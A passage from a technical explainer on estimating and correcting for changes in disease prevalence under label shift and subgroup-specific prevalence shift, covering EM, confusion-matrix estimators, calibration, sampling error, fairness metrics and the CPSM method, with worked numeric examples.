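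EM's final estimate is the prevalence under which the observed predictions are most likely. Garg and colleagues point out that this likelihood is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one, and other optimisation methods would reach the same answer. The Conditional Probability Shift Model (CPSM) of Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, which lets prevalence vary with age or sex, also uses EM.

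### Consistency and calibration

If the confusion matrix is invertible, the confusion-matrix estimator is consistent under label shift, meaning it converges on the true prevalence as the samples grow. For a single disease, the matrix is invertible as long as the model's sensitivity differs from its false positive rate. If the two are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. The estimator is consistent even if the model is badly calibrated, because developers measure the model's error rates on source patients instead of inferring them from its predicted risks.

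EM relies on the predicted risks. Garg and colleagues prove that it is consistent if the model is calibrated in the source and the predicted risks are distributed differently among the sick and the healthy. The model must be calibrated at every level of risk, not only on average. Of the source patients with a predicted risk of 0.3, 30% must be sick, and likewise for every other value.

The model must also be able to tell patients apart, but it does not have to do so well. A model that used only a patient's temperature could be calibrated, and EM would then still converge on the true prevalence, though it would need more patients. A model that gives everyone the source prevalence is perfectly calibrated, but EM would return its initial guess of the prevalence.

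With three or more diagnoses, the probabilities must be calibrated jointly. Garg and colleagues show that calibrating each one separately is not enough. For a single disease, joint and separate calibration are equivalent because the probability of being healthy is one minus the probability of being sick.

To see what miscalibration does, consider a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, in a source where half the patients are sick. The correct risks are 0.8 for flagged patients and 0.2 for the rest. An overconfident model might instead predict 0.9 and 0.1, and an underconfident one 0.7 and 0.3. With a very large target sample, EM would give these estimates:

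| True target prevalence | Calibrated model | Overconfident model | Underconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 42.5% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 27.5% | 5% |

EM underestimates the change in prevalence with the overconfident model and overestimates it with the underconfident model. Garg and colleagues derive the general formula for an example of this kind. The error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. The confusion-matrix estimator would estimate the prevalence correctly in every row.

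Developers can prevent this error by recalibrating the model on source patients it was not trained on, since they know those patients' diagnoses. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, measured how much this helps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed the class frequencies at random 50 times and compared EM, their new method LEIP, and RLLS, a version of the confusion-matrix estimator that shrinks the weights towards one. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights, multiplied by 1,000, under the strongest shift they tested, with 2,500 images for recalibration.

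| Recalibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| One scaling factor for all classes | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| One scaling factor, plus a constant for each class | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| A scaling factor and a constant for each class | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

EM's error was almost three times that of RLLS without recalibration, but less than a quarter of it with the most flexible recalibration. The constants in the recalibration matter because a single scaling factor can change a model's confidence but cannot correct a bias towards one class. For a model of a single disease, the equivalent is to re-estimate both the slope and the intercept of the log odds. Under the mildest shift, EM's error was slightly lower than that of RLLS even without recalibration (1.45 against 1.62), which fits the finding that miscalibration does more damage as the shift grows.

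LEIP replaces EM's repeated averaging with a single pass through the uncertain cases. It first counts the predicted classes of the images the model is most confident about. It then goes through the remaining images in order of decreasing confidence. For each one, it corrects the probabilities using the count so far, assigns the image to its most likely class and updates the count. A final pass corrects the probabilities for all the images and counts the classes again.

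Zhang and colleagues found LEIP more accurate than EM in every row of the table, but they did not test it on patients. LEIP is poorly suited to many clinical models because it relies on the model being confident and correct about most cases, and it counts only each case's most likely class. In the EM example above, the source risk is below 0.5 even for flagged patients, so LEIP would classify everyone as healthy and estimate a prevalence of zero, although 30% of the patients are sick.

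Their results also show that a better prevalence estimate does not necessarily improve classification. Under the strongest shift, correcting the probabilities raised accuracy slightly but clearly lowered average sensitivity across classes, because it made the model less likely to choose classes that had become rare.

A hospital may be unable to recalibrate a model it has bought if it lacks the data to check it. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied a similar case with Jev, a commercial AI model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They changed the class frequencies in five text datasets and applied EM without recalibrating Jev. On posts labelled for hate speech, where Jev was worst calibrated, EM reduced the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy only from 0.271 to 0.254. Recalibrating on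 labelled posts before applying EM reduced the gap to 0.071. EM also helped a little on financial news, but it had no statistically significant effect on the three datasets where Jev was better calibrated.

EM therefore removed some of the error caused by the shift but left most of the original miscalibration. In a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities, Iqbal and colleagues found that EM's estimates became less accurate as calibration worsened, especially for underconfident models, as in the example above. The estimates were still much closer to the true class frequencies than the uncorrected ones. EM also cannot raise a probability of exactly zero, which Jev gave to the correct answer in 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the dataset.

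A miscalibrated model also makes it unclear which source prevalence to put into the formula, because the model's average predicted risk in the source may differ from the share of source patients who were actually sick. Iqbal and colleagues got better results with the average prediction. When they used the true class frequencies, EM made Jev's calibration worse than no correction did on the hate-speech and financial datasets. Zhang and colleagues, however, got better results with the true frequencies for their uncalibrated image model. The two figures are the same for a calibrated model, which is another reason to recalibrate first.

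### Sampling error and rare diseases

Consistency describes what happens with unlimited data. In a real sample, the share of flagged patients varies by chance, and the confusion-matrix estimator divides that variation by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. If the source sample is so large that the error rates are known exactly, the formula that Vaz and colleagues derive reduces to

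standard error = √[a × (1 − a) / n] / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

where a is the share flagged and n is the number of target patients. The table applies it to 1,000 patients with a prevalence of 10% and a test with a false positive rate of 0.1.

| Sensitivity | Sensitivity − false positive rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
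| 0.2 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

If the hospital knew all 1,000 diagnoses, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points. At a sensitivity of 0.2, the standard error is about as large as the prevalence.

The prevalence of a rare disease is hard to estimate from test results, even with a good test. At a prevalence of 1%, a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 flags about 107 of 1,000 patients, only eight of whom are sick. Chance variation in the number of false positives, about 99 on average, obscures the eight real cases, and the standard error of the estimated prevalence is 1.4 percentage points. Reducing it to a quarter of a point would take about 31,000 patients, compared with about 1,600 if their diagnoses were known.

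The false positive rate also has to be very accurate. If the true rate is 10% but the source data give 11%, the estimated prevalence falls from 1% to below zero. At a prevalence of 30%, the same error lowers the estimate only to 29%. Errors of this size are common, since the standard error of a false positive rate measured on 1,000 healthy patients is about one point. The odds correction then magnifies the problem because it depends on the ratio of the two prevalences, so estimating 2% instead of 1% roughly doubles every patient's odds.

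Vaz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no estimator's mean squared error can shrink faster than in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the smaller sample, either the labelled source or the unlabelled target. Adding unlabelled target records therefore helps only up to a point, and even a million of them cannot make up for a source sample of a few hundred patients.

Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, simulated these effects with a single feature that followed a bell curve in each group. With 500 target patients, a prevalence of 20% and an effectively unlimited source sample, the 90% confidence interval of the confusion-matrix estimate was 8.5 percentage points wide when the feature had an AUC of 0.96 and 19.1 points wide when the AUC was 0.76. For maximum likelihood, the estimate that EM computes, the widths were 7.4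 and 15.1 points. A fairly inaccurate classifier therefore gives much wider intervals, although it still avoids systematic error in large samples. Some earlier researchers had considered such a classifier good enough for estimating prevalence.

With only 50 target patients and a prevalence of 5%, the confusion-matrix estimate was exactly zero in 24 of 100 simulations at the higher AUC and 38 at the lower one. These zeros occur because analysts replace impossible negative estimates with zero. Putting a prevalence of zero into the odds correction would give every patient a risk of zero.

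Tasche also shows that it is easy to overstate the precision of a prevalence estimate. With a source sample of 100 patients, 90% confidence intervals that treated the error rates as exact contained the true prevalence in only 69% of simulations. Resampling both the source and the target patients (bootstrapping) raised this to 95% but made the intervals almost twice as wide.

EM is more precise than the confusion-matrix estimator because it uses the predicted risks, not just the predicted classes. In experiments on simulated data and images, Garg and colleagues found that EM's mean squared error could be between a half and a tenth of the confusion-matrix estimator's, depending on the shift. EM's advantage disappeared when they gave it only the predicted class of each case. When they grouped the predicted probabilities into more bins, the error fell steadily. They also split EM's error into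 a part due to the limited number of target cases, which shrinks as more arrive, and a part due to miscalibration, which does not. A hospital that trusts its recalibration should therefore prefer EM, and one that has only its model's published error rates can still use the confusion-matrix estimator.

### When label shift holds only approximately

Patients at two hospitals never differ only in prevalence, so it matters how the estimators behave when the label shift assumption is slightly wrong. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that maximum likelihood, and therefore EM, is robust in a limited sense. If a small share of the target patients are unlike anyone in the source, perhaps because they have a new disease, then with high probability the squared error of the estimated prevalence is at most a constant times the sum of that share and a term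 that shrinks as the sample grows. This bound holds whatever the unusual patients look like, and a similar bound covers models whose predicted risks are slightly wrong.

The result rules out a sudden collapse, but a hospital cannot use it to judge how far to trust an estimate. One of the constants in the proof is 2.1 million, so the bound is far too loose to give a margin of error for a sample of realistic size. The share of unusual patients that does little harm also shrinks as the sample grows, because there is less random error to mask the bias they cause. By Lecestre's formula, these patients make little difference if their share is well below about 1.2% in a sample of 1,000, or about 0.17% in a sample of 10,000.

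A small violation can matter when the disease is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a new condition, and a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 flags all 20. If 10% of the other patients have the disease the test was designed to detect, the confusion-matrix estimate of its prevalence is 12.4%. If only 1% have it, the estimate is 3.6%.

Larger violations can make the correction worse than no correction. In the Boston intensive care data described earlier, sepsis became slightly rarer, but the old model raised so many more false alarms that it would have flagged about 38% of the later patients. Using the old error rates, the confusion-matrix estimator would have put the prevalence of sepsis at (0.382 − 0.28) / (0.65 − 0.28), or about 28%, when it was 10.6%. The hospital would then have multiplied every patient's odds by about 2.6, when the actual change in prevalence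 required lowering them by about a fifth. The calculation would not have revealed the mistake, since 28% is a possible prevalence.

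## Prevalence that changes differently in each subgroup

A label-shift correction multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same factor. If the disease has become rarer among the young and more common among the old, the right factor is below one for young patients and above one for old patients, so no single factor works for both. Giving each group its own factor solves this and requires only a weaker assumption than label shift.

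### The definition

Under within-group prevalence shift, prevalence may change by a different amount in each subgroup. But patients with the same diagnosis in the same subgroup have the same distribution of features in the source and the target:

p(y | z) ≠ q(y | z), but p(x | y, z) = q(x | y, z)

If z is the age group, the second part means that young influenza patients have the same symptoms in both populations. The same must be true of old influenza patients, and of young and old patients without influenza.

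Researchers have described this shift under several names. Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, treated it as a prior probability shift within subgroups. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk call it conditional probability shift, and Asiaee and Aryan (2026) name it in their title, *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, explain why medical records call for this assumption. Label shift fits age poorly, as described earlier, and covariate shift fits symptoms poorly because symptoms do not cause disease. A record that contains both age and symptoms needs an assumption that treats them differently.

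The assumption allows symptoms to differ between age groups, as long as each group's symptoms are the same in the source as in the target. For example, Cheng and colleagues describe minors and seniors who have more severe symptoms than other adults.

The prevalence of colorectal cancer is currently moving in opposite directions in younger and older adults. According to the American Cancer Society's *Rectal Cancer Incidence Rising After Decades of Decline* (2026), new diagnoses in the United States are rising by 3% a year among people aged 20 to 49 and falling by more than 2% a year among those aged 65 and over. If those rates held for ten years, the risk would rise by about a third in the younger group and fall by nearly a fifth in the older one. The features of patients with the disease may also have changed, because rectal cancers now make up 32% of cases, up from 27% in the mid-2000s,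 and a tumour in the rectum may cause different symptoms from one higher up in the colon.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* suggests two other causes: a new contraceptive pill, which would affect women but not men, and updated diagnostic criteria that fit one group better than the old ones did. The second example is doubtful because new criteria also change which patients count as sick, and therefore what a typical sick patient looks like.

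Biswas and Mukherjee found an uneven shift in COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants. Between 2013 and 2014, the recorded share who reoffended rose from 33% to 64% among white defendants and from 49% to 71% among Black defendants. The odds rose by a factor of 3.6 for white defendants and 2.5 for Black defendants. Reoffending among white defendants is unlikely to have nearly doubled in a year, so part of the change probably reflects which cases entered the dataset. As with the renamed kidney test described earlier, a correction would adjust for the recorded change whether or not reoffending itself had changed.

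### How it differs from other shifts

The simplest way to compare the shifts is by how much each one changes the log odds of disease for a patient with given features. Cheng and colleagues point out that this change is zero under covariate shift and the same for every patient under label shift.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Change in a patient's log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Mix of features | Risk for given features | None |
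| Age mix alone | Share of patients in each age group | Prevalence in each age group, and features given age and diagnosis | None |
| Label shift | Overall prevalence | All features, including age, given diagnosis | The same for everyone |
| Within-group prevalence shift | Prevalence in each age group, and possibly the age mix | Other features given age and diagnosis | Different in each age group |

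Label shift is a special case of within-group prevalence shift. It requires the age distribution to stay the same among the sick and among the healthy. By Bayes' rule, the prevalence odds in every age group then change by the same factor, so prevalence cannot fall in one group and rise in another. Suppose that 20% of the young and 40% of the old have a disease, that the two groups are equally large, and that the overall prevalence odds double. Under label shift, prevalence rises to 33% among the young and 57% among the old. The share of old patients also rises, from 50% to 54%, because the sick are older on average and now make up more of the population.

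A change in the age mix alone is easily mistaken for a change in prevalence within age groups, because it also changes overall prevalence. If old patients become 80% of the population in this example, overall prevalence rises from 30% to 36% even if prevalence within each group stays the same. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk show that the posterior probability of disease given age and symptoms does not change in this case, so a model that includes age needs no correction. A pooled correction, even one that used the true overall prevalence, would multiply everyone's odds by 1.31, wrongly raising a young patient's risk from 0.20 to 0.25 and an old patient's from 0.40 to 0.47. If the model leaves out age, however, the risk for a given set of symptoms does change, because more of the patients with those symptoms are old.

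A change in the age mix can also violate the label shift assumption for symptoms. If sick old people have higher fevers than sick young people, the average fever among the sick will rise as the population ages, even though the disease has not changed at any age.

Sparse joint shift is a broader category than within-group prevalence shift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, define it as a change in the joint distribution of the diagnosis and a limited number of features, while the distribution of the remaining features, given the diagnosis and those features, stays the same. Their example is a company whose customers leave more often than before in some American states and less often in others. The formula p(x | y, z) = q(x | y, z) holds for both kinds of shift, but sparse joint shift includes the case where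 only the age mix changes, which Teisseyre and Mielniczuk exclude because it does not change the posterior. In within-group prevalence shift, the analyst chooses z in advance, whereas Chen and colleagues do not assume that the shifted features are known, so their method, SEES, searches for them.

Tasche proves in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2023) that these assumptions are nested. If the formula holds when z is age, it also holds when z is age and sex, or any larger set of features that includes age. Adding variables to z therefore weakens the assumption and makes it more likely to hold. If z included every feature, the assumption would hold for any shift, but no features would be left to estimate the new prevalence from. Chen and colleagues show that the problem has no solution without some assumption, because two target populations can have identical features but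 different rates of disease.

*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) makes the connection with label shift in another way, by treating the diagnosis and the subgroup as one combined label. With two age groups there are four labels: young and sick, young and healthy, old and sick, old and healthy. The formula p(x | y, z) = q(x | y, z) is then the ordinary label-shift assumption for the combined label, so the standard label-shift methods apply.

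### Correcting the risk within a subgroup

The derivation of the odds correction in the previous section works again if every probability is conditional on the subgroup. The likelihood ratio within subgroup z is the same in the source and the target, so it cancels:

target odds = source odds × (target prevalence odds in z / source prevalence odds in z)

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk prove the equivalent result for any number of diagnoses. The formula depends on the prevalence within the patient's subgroup but not on the size of any subgroup, so it still holds if the age mix changes at the same time.

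In the two-age-group example from the first section, prevalence falls from 20% to 10% in the young and rises from 40% to 50% in the old. The factors are (1/9) / (1/4) = 0.44 for the young and 1 / (2/3) = 1.5 for the old. For a young patient with a predicted risk of 0.20, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.11, which gives a corrected risk of 0.10. For an old patient with a predicted risk of 0.40, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1, which gives a corrected risk of 0.50.

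A pooled correction that used the true overall prevalence, 30% in both populations, would leave every risk unchanged.

| Predicted risk | Corrected risk if young | Corrected risk if old | Risk after pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

If doctors want to treat everyone whose real risk is at least 10%, the cut-off for the uncorrected predictions should be 20% for young patients and about 7% for old patients. With a 10% cut-off for everyone, they would treat young patients whose real risk is as low as 5% and miss some old patients whose real risk is above 10%.

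The correction can also change how patients rank by predicted risk. For example, it could lower a young patient's risk from 0.50 to 0.31 and raise an old patient's from 0.40 to 0.50. A pooled correction cannot change the ranking, because it shifts everyone's log odds by the same amount.

The overall AUC can therefore change under within-group prevalence shift, but not under label shift. For example, a crude model that uses only a patient's age group has an AUC of 0.62 in the source and 0.74 in the target, where age group predicts disease better. If prevalence had instead moved to 30% in both groups, the AUC would have fallen to 0.50. In chest X-rays, Sun and colleagues found that the AUC of an uncorrected model steadily declined as they moved the correlation between diagnosis and subgroup away from its source value. The earlier rule, that a falling AUC means something other than prevalence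 has changed, is therefore safe only within a subgroup, where the AUC stays the same, as Asiaee and Aryan prove.

The correction starts from the source posterior given both x and z, so the model has to be calibrated within each subgroup, not only on average. A model that leaves out age is often miscalibrated within age groups. Developers can recalibrate it within each age group of the source data, where the diagnoses are known, before correcting for the new prevalence.

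### The bias of a pooled estimate

The pooled correction above used the true overall prevalence. A hospital without diagnoses has to estimate it, and the pooled estimate can also be wrong when prevalence shifts within groups.

The confusion-matrix estimator assumes that the model's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in the target as in the source. This holds within each age group, because the distribution of features given age and diagnosis has not changed. But the overall sensitivity is an average over the age groups, weighted by each group's share of the sick patients. If a larger share of the sick patients are old in the target, the average moves towards the sensitivity for old patients. The overall false positive rate depends in the same way on the age mix of the healthy patients.

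Let S and F be the pooled sensitivity and false positive rate in the source, S′ and F′ their values in the target, and θ the true target prevalence. The share of target patients flagged is θS′ + (1 − θ)F′. The hospital does not know S′ and F′, so it uses the source values and obtains

estimate = [θS′ + (1 − θ)F′ − F] / (S − F)

Subtracting θ from both sides gives the bias:

bias = [θ(S′ − S) + (1 − θ)(F′ − F)] / (S − F)

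Suppose the model in the example with two age groups works better in the young. Its sensitivity is 0.9 in the young and 0.7 in the old, and its false positive rate is 0.05 in the young and 0.20 in the old.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sick who are young | 33% | 17% |
| Share of the healthy who are young | 57% | 64% |
| Pooled sensitivity | 0.767 | 0.733 |
| Pooled false positive rate | 0.114 | 0.104 |
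| Share of patients flagged | 31.0% | 29.3% |

The pooled estimate of prevalence is (0.2925 − 0.1143) / (0.7667 − 0.1143), or 27.3%, but the true prevalence is 30%. The bias formula gives the same gap: [0.3 × (−0.033) + 0.7 × (−0.011)] / 0.652 = −0.027. Adding more target patients would not remove this bias, because it comes from using the wrong error rates, not from chance.

Although the error is less than three percentage points, the resulting correction moves old patients' predicted risk in the wrong direction. It multiplies everyone's odds by 0.88, so an old patient's predicted risk falls from 0.40 to 0.37 when it should rise to 0.50. A young patient's risk falls only from 0.20 to 0.18 when it should fall to 0.10.

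Applying the same estimator separately in each group recovers the correct prevalences. The model flags 13.5% of young target patients, so their estimated prevalence is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), or 10%. It flags 45% of old target patients, so theirs is (0.45 − 0.20) / (0.7 − 0.20), or 50%. The only extra requirement is that the model's sensitivity differ from its false positive rate in every group. If the model could distinguish patients with the disease from those without it only among the young, we could not use it to estimate prevalence among the old, even if its pooled error rates looked good.

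The pooled bias disappears if the error rates are equal across groups, because the average error rates then don't depend on the ages of the sick and the healthy. The test from the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 at every age, flags 31% of the target patients, so the pooled estimate is (0.31 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 30%. The hospital would correctly conclude that overall prevalence had not changed. It would therefore leave every predicted risk as it was, even though all of them were now wrong.

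The bias can also be close to zero when error rates differ, because the two terms in the formula can cancel. A model that uses age and applies the same cut-off to everyone may well flag old people more often, whether sick or healthy. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.7 in the young and 0.9 in the old, with false positive rates of 0.05 and 0.20 as before. The sick are older in the target, which raises the pooled sensitivity, but the healthy are younger, which lowers the pooled false positive rate. The pooled estimate is then 30.3%, which is almost exactly right.

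The pooled EM estimator has a similar problem. In this example, if the model combines the test from the first section with age, EM estimates an overall prevalence of 30.7%. This is slightly off the true value because EM uses the predicted risks, whose distribution among the sick changes when the sick become older. Neither estimate shows that prevalence has halved in the young. If a hospital later checked a sample of diagnoses and found an overall prevalence of 30%, it would confirm its estimate but not learn that its predicted risks were wrong.

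### What happens to fairness between groups

The pooled bias disappears when error rates are equal in every subgroup. This condition, called equalised odds, is also a common definition of fairness. Two others are demographic parity, where the model flags the same share of each group, and predictive parity, where the positive predictive value is the same in each group. Developers usually check these properties in the source, and Asiaee and Aryan work out which of them still hold after prevalence shifts within groups.

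If equalised odds held before the shift, it still holds afterwards. A fixed model flags patients based only on their features and group, and the distribution of features given group and diagnosis does not change, so each group's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) had already listed the general condition behind this result. Asiaee and Aryan add formulas for what happens to the other two fairness definitions.

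The share of a group that the model flags is a straight-line function of prevalence:

share flagged = false positive rate + prevalence × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Within the group, the positive predictive value follows the formula from the first section, so it changes nonlinearly with prevalence. The table shows the results of both formulas for the two age groups, using the test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1.

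| | Young, source | Young, target | Old, source | Old, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share flagged | 24% | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The test satisfies equalised odds throughout, but the gap between subgroups in the share of patients flagged grows from 14 to 28 percentage points, and the gap in positive predictive value grows from 0.18 to 0.42.

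Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful model can flag two groups at equal rates both before and after a shift only by coincidence, because the change in prevalence multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate must be the same in both groups. If prevalence falls in one group and rises in the other, this is impossible for any model that does better than chance in both. They remark that equal flagging also continues if prevalence changes by the same ratio in each group, but this contradicts their formula. If prevalence doubles from 10% to 20% in one group and from 20% to 40% in another, the test in the table flags an extra 7% of the first group and an extra 14% of the second.

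Asiaee and Aryan say only that predictive parity requires the prevalences to satisfy a nonlinear constraint. The constraint is simpler when written in odds. The odds that a flagged patient is sick equal the group's prevalence odds multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to the false positive rate. If the predictive values were equal before the shift, they stay equal only if the prevalence odds change by the same factor in both groups. A single correction factor would also be right for everyone only in that case.

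To check the theory, Asiaee and Aryan simulated two groups with source prevalences of 30% and 50% and varied the target prevalences between 10% and 70%. The gap in error rates, measured as the difference in sensitivity plus the difference in false positive rate, stayed at about 0.03. The gap between the shares of each group flagged ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2, close to what the formula predicted.

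They then swapped the prevalences, so that the first group had 50% and the second 30%, and tested a procedure that restores equal flagging. The procedure estimates each group's new prevalence, corrects the risks and chooses a separate cut-off for each group. The table compares this procedure with choosing separate cut-offs without correcting the risks.

| | Accuracy | Gap in share flagged | Gap in error rates | Gap in positive predictive value |
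|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| Separate cut-offs only | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| Correction with EM, then separate cut-offs | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |

The separate cut-offs produced nearly all of the reduction in the flagging gap. The correction reduced it by a further 0.003, far less than the variation between simulation runs. Equal flagging also increased the gap in error rates fivefold and the gap in predictive value by more than half.

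Asiaee and Aryan repeated the test on Adult, an American census dataset, predicting high income with men and women as the groups. With target prevalences of 15% and 40%, the procedure cut the gap in flagging from 0.189 to 0.013, and accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.821. With prevalences of 20% and 25%, the gap fell from 0.149 to 0.004, and accuracy fell only from 0.855 to 0.850. These results and the simulation confirm the mathematics, but they are not evidence that real shifts take this form, because in both tests the researchers created the shift themselves and kept the distribution of features fixed within each combination of group and outcome.

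Flagging two groups at the same rate forces more errors when their prevalences are further apart. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* cites the result that, under equal flagging, a model's error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. That minimum is 20 percentage points with prevalences of 20% and 40%, and 40 points after the shift to 10% and 50%. The paper also tested removing group information from a model's internal representation, which forces equal flagging. On one Dutch dataset, this lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. Removing only the group differences among people with the same outcome, which leads to equal error rates, lowered it to 0.89.

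The error rates stay equal across groups only if the model is left uncorrected. If the hospital corrects the risks within each group and treats everyone whose corrected risk is above 10%, the cut-off on the original scale becomes 20% for the young and 7% for the old, as calculated above. Sensitivity and the false positive rate then fall in the young and rise in the old. When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot both have equal error rates and be calibrated in each group. Calibration is the better choice for decisions about individual patients, because a doctor who knew only that the error rates were equal could not tell that a flag means a much lower chance of disease in a young patient than in an old one.

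Error rates that are equal across subgroups may become unequal when a model is used in a different setting. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted a model that predicts long stays in intensive care so that its error rates were almost identical across age groups in general units. When they applied it to cardiac units, the gap in error rates was 0.16, compared with 0.05 for the unadjusted model. In a second test, the accuracy of a model for skin conditions differed across age groups by one percentage point in American patients and by 13 points in Colombian patients. Prevalence differed between the two countries even among patients of the same age and sex, but so did the photographs of patients with the same condition, age and sex.

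## Estimating subgroup prevalence without diagnoses

In the example with two age groups, the confusion-matrix estimator found a prevalence of 10% in the young and 50% in the old without any target diagnoses. This worked because the model distinguished sick patients from healthy ones in both groups. Other methods apply the same principle to age in years, or search for the conditioning variable when it is unknown. None of these methods works if the features carry no information about the disease within a subgroup, and all become imprecise when that information is weak or the subgroup is small.

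### When the features determine prevalence

Within a subgroup, as under label shift, only the proportions of sick and healthy patients are unknown. If sick and healthy patients have different feature distributions, each prevalence produces a different mixture of the two, so the mixture the hospital observes can come from only one prevalence.

Chen and colleagues state this requirement as linear independence. For a single disease, it means that in every subgroup the remaining features must be distributed differently among the sick than among the healthy, though the difference can be small. With three or more diagnoses, pairwise differences are not enough, because if patients with one infection looked like an even mixture of patients with two others, a rise in the first would be indistinguishable from a rise in both of the others.

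The condition fails if a model has learned only that the disease is more common in old people. Suppose the model flags every old patient and no young ones. In the source population of the 30% example, its pooled sensitivity is 0.67 and its false positive rate is 0.43, so it appears informative. But half the target patients are old, so the model flags half of them however prevalence has changed, and the pooled estimate of prevalence is always 30%. Within each group, sensitivity equals the false positive rate, and the confusion-matrix formula divides zero by zero. EM fails less visibly because, when run within each group, it returns the source prevalences it started from, 20% and 40%, even if the true prevalences have changed.

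Tasche proves a related result for two diagnoses: the target cannot be recovered this way if the remaining features add no information about the diagnosis beyond the conditioning variable. As stated, the result only requires the features to add information somewhere in the population, which is too weak. If symptoms distinguished the sick from the healthy among the young but not among the old, they would meet this requirement, yet the prevalence among the old would remain unknown. The calculation in Tasche's proof shows that the features must add information in every subgroup. A hospital can check this before using a correction, because the check involves only source patients, whose diagnoses are known. If a model has an AUC near 0.5 among the source patients over 80, it cannot be used to estimate the prevalence in that group.

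The requirement is stricter if nobody knows which features have shifted. Suppose a record contains age, fever and cough, and prevalence has shifted by age. To rule out the explanation that it shifted by fever, cough must still separate the sick from the healthy among patients of the same age with a fever, and among those without one. If two unknown features may shift, the other features must separate the sick from the healthy among patients who match on as many as four features. Chen and colleagues point out that if more than half of the features may shift, there may be no other features left to separate these patients.

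### A separate estimate in each group

The simplest method, used in the two-group example, estimates each subgroup's prevalence by applying the confusion-matrix formula with that subgroup's own error rates, then uses the estimate to correct each patient's risk. Tasche gives a version for any number of diagnoses.

The overall prevalence is the average of the group estimates, weighted by each group's share of the target patients. In the example, half of 10% plus half of 50% gives 30%.

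EM can replace the confusion matrix if the model is calibrated within each group. Either way, the hospital must choose the groups in advance and cut continuous variables such as age into bands. The method then estimates prevalence in each band separately, so the estimate for people aged 60 to 69 does not use data from those aged 70 to 79.

### CPSM

The Conditional Probability Shift Model of Teisseyre and Mielniczuk links the groups with a regression. For a single disease and one conditioning variable, it assumes

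log odds of q(y = 1 | z) = b₀ + b₁ × z

If z is age in years, two numbers describe the target prevalence at every age. The formula can include several conditioning variables, each with its own coefficient. A version for several diagnoses has a set of coefficients for each diagnosis.

If the diagnoses were known, fitting this regression would be routine. CPSM fits it with an extended version of the EM estimator:

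1. On source patients, fit a model for the posterior p(y | x, z) and a regression for the prevalence p(y | z).
2. Choose starting values for b₀ and b₁, such as those that reproduce the source prevalences.
3. E-step: correct every target patient's risk with the within-group odds formula, as if the current regression gave the right target prevalence.
4. M-step: refit the regression, with the corrected risks in place of the missing diagnoses. A patient with a corrected risk of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a sick patient and 0.3 of a healthy one.
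5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the coefficients settle.

Ordinary EM differs only in step 4, where it averages all the corrected risks to get a single prevalence. The table shows the method applied to the 30% example, using a model with a sensitivity of 0.9 in the young and 0.7 in the old, and a false positive rate of 0.05 in the young and 0.20 in the old.

| Round | Guess for the young | Guess for the old |
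|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 11.3% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 45.8% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 49.3% |
| Final | 10.0% | 50.0% |

If young patients have z = 0 and old patients z = 1, the coefficient b₁ rises from 0.98 to 2.20. The prevalence estimate for old patients takes more rounds to converge because the model separates sick from healthy patients less well in that group. Stopping after four rounds would have left that estimate more than four percentage points too low.

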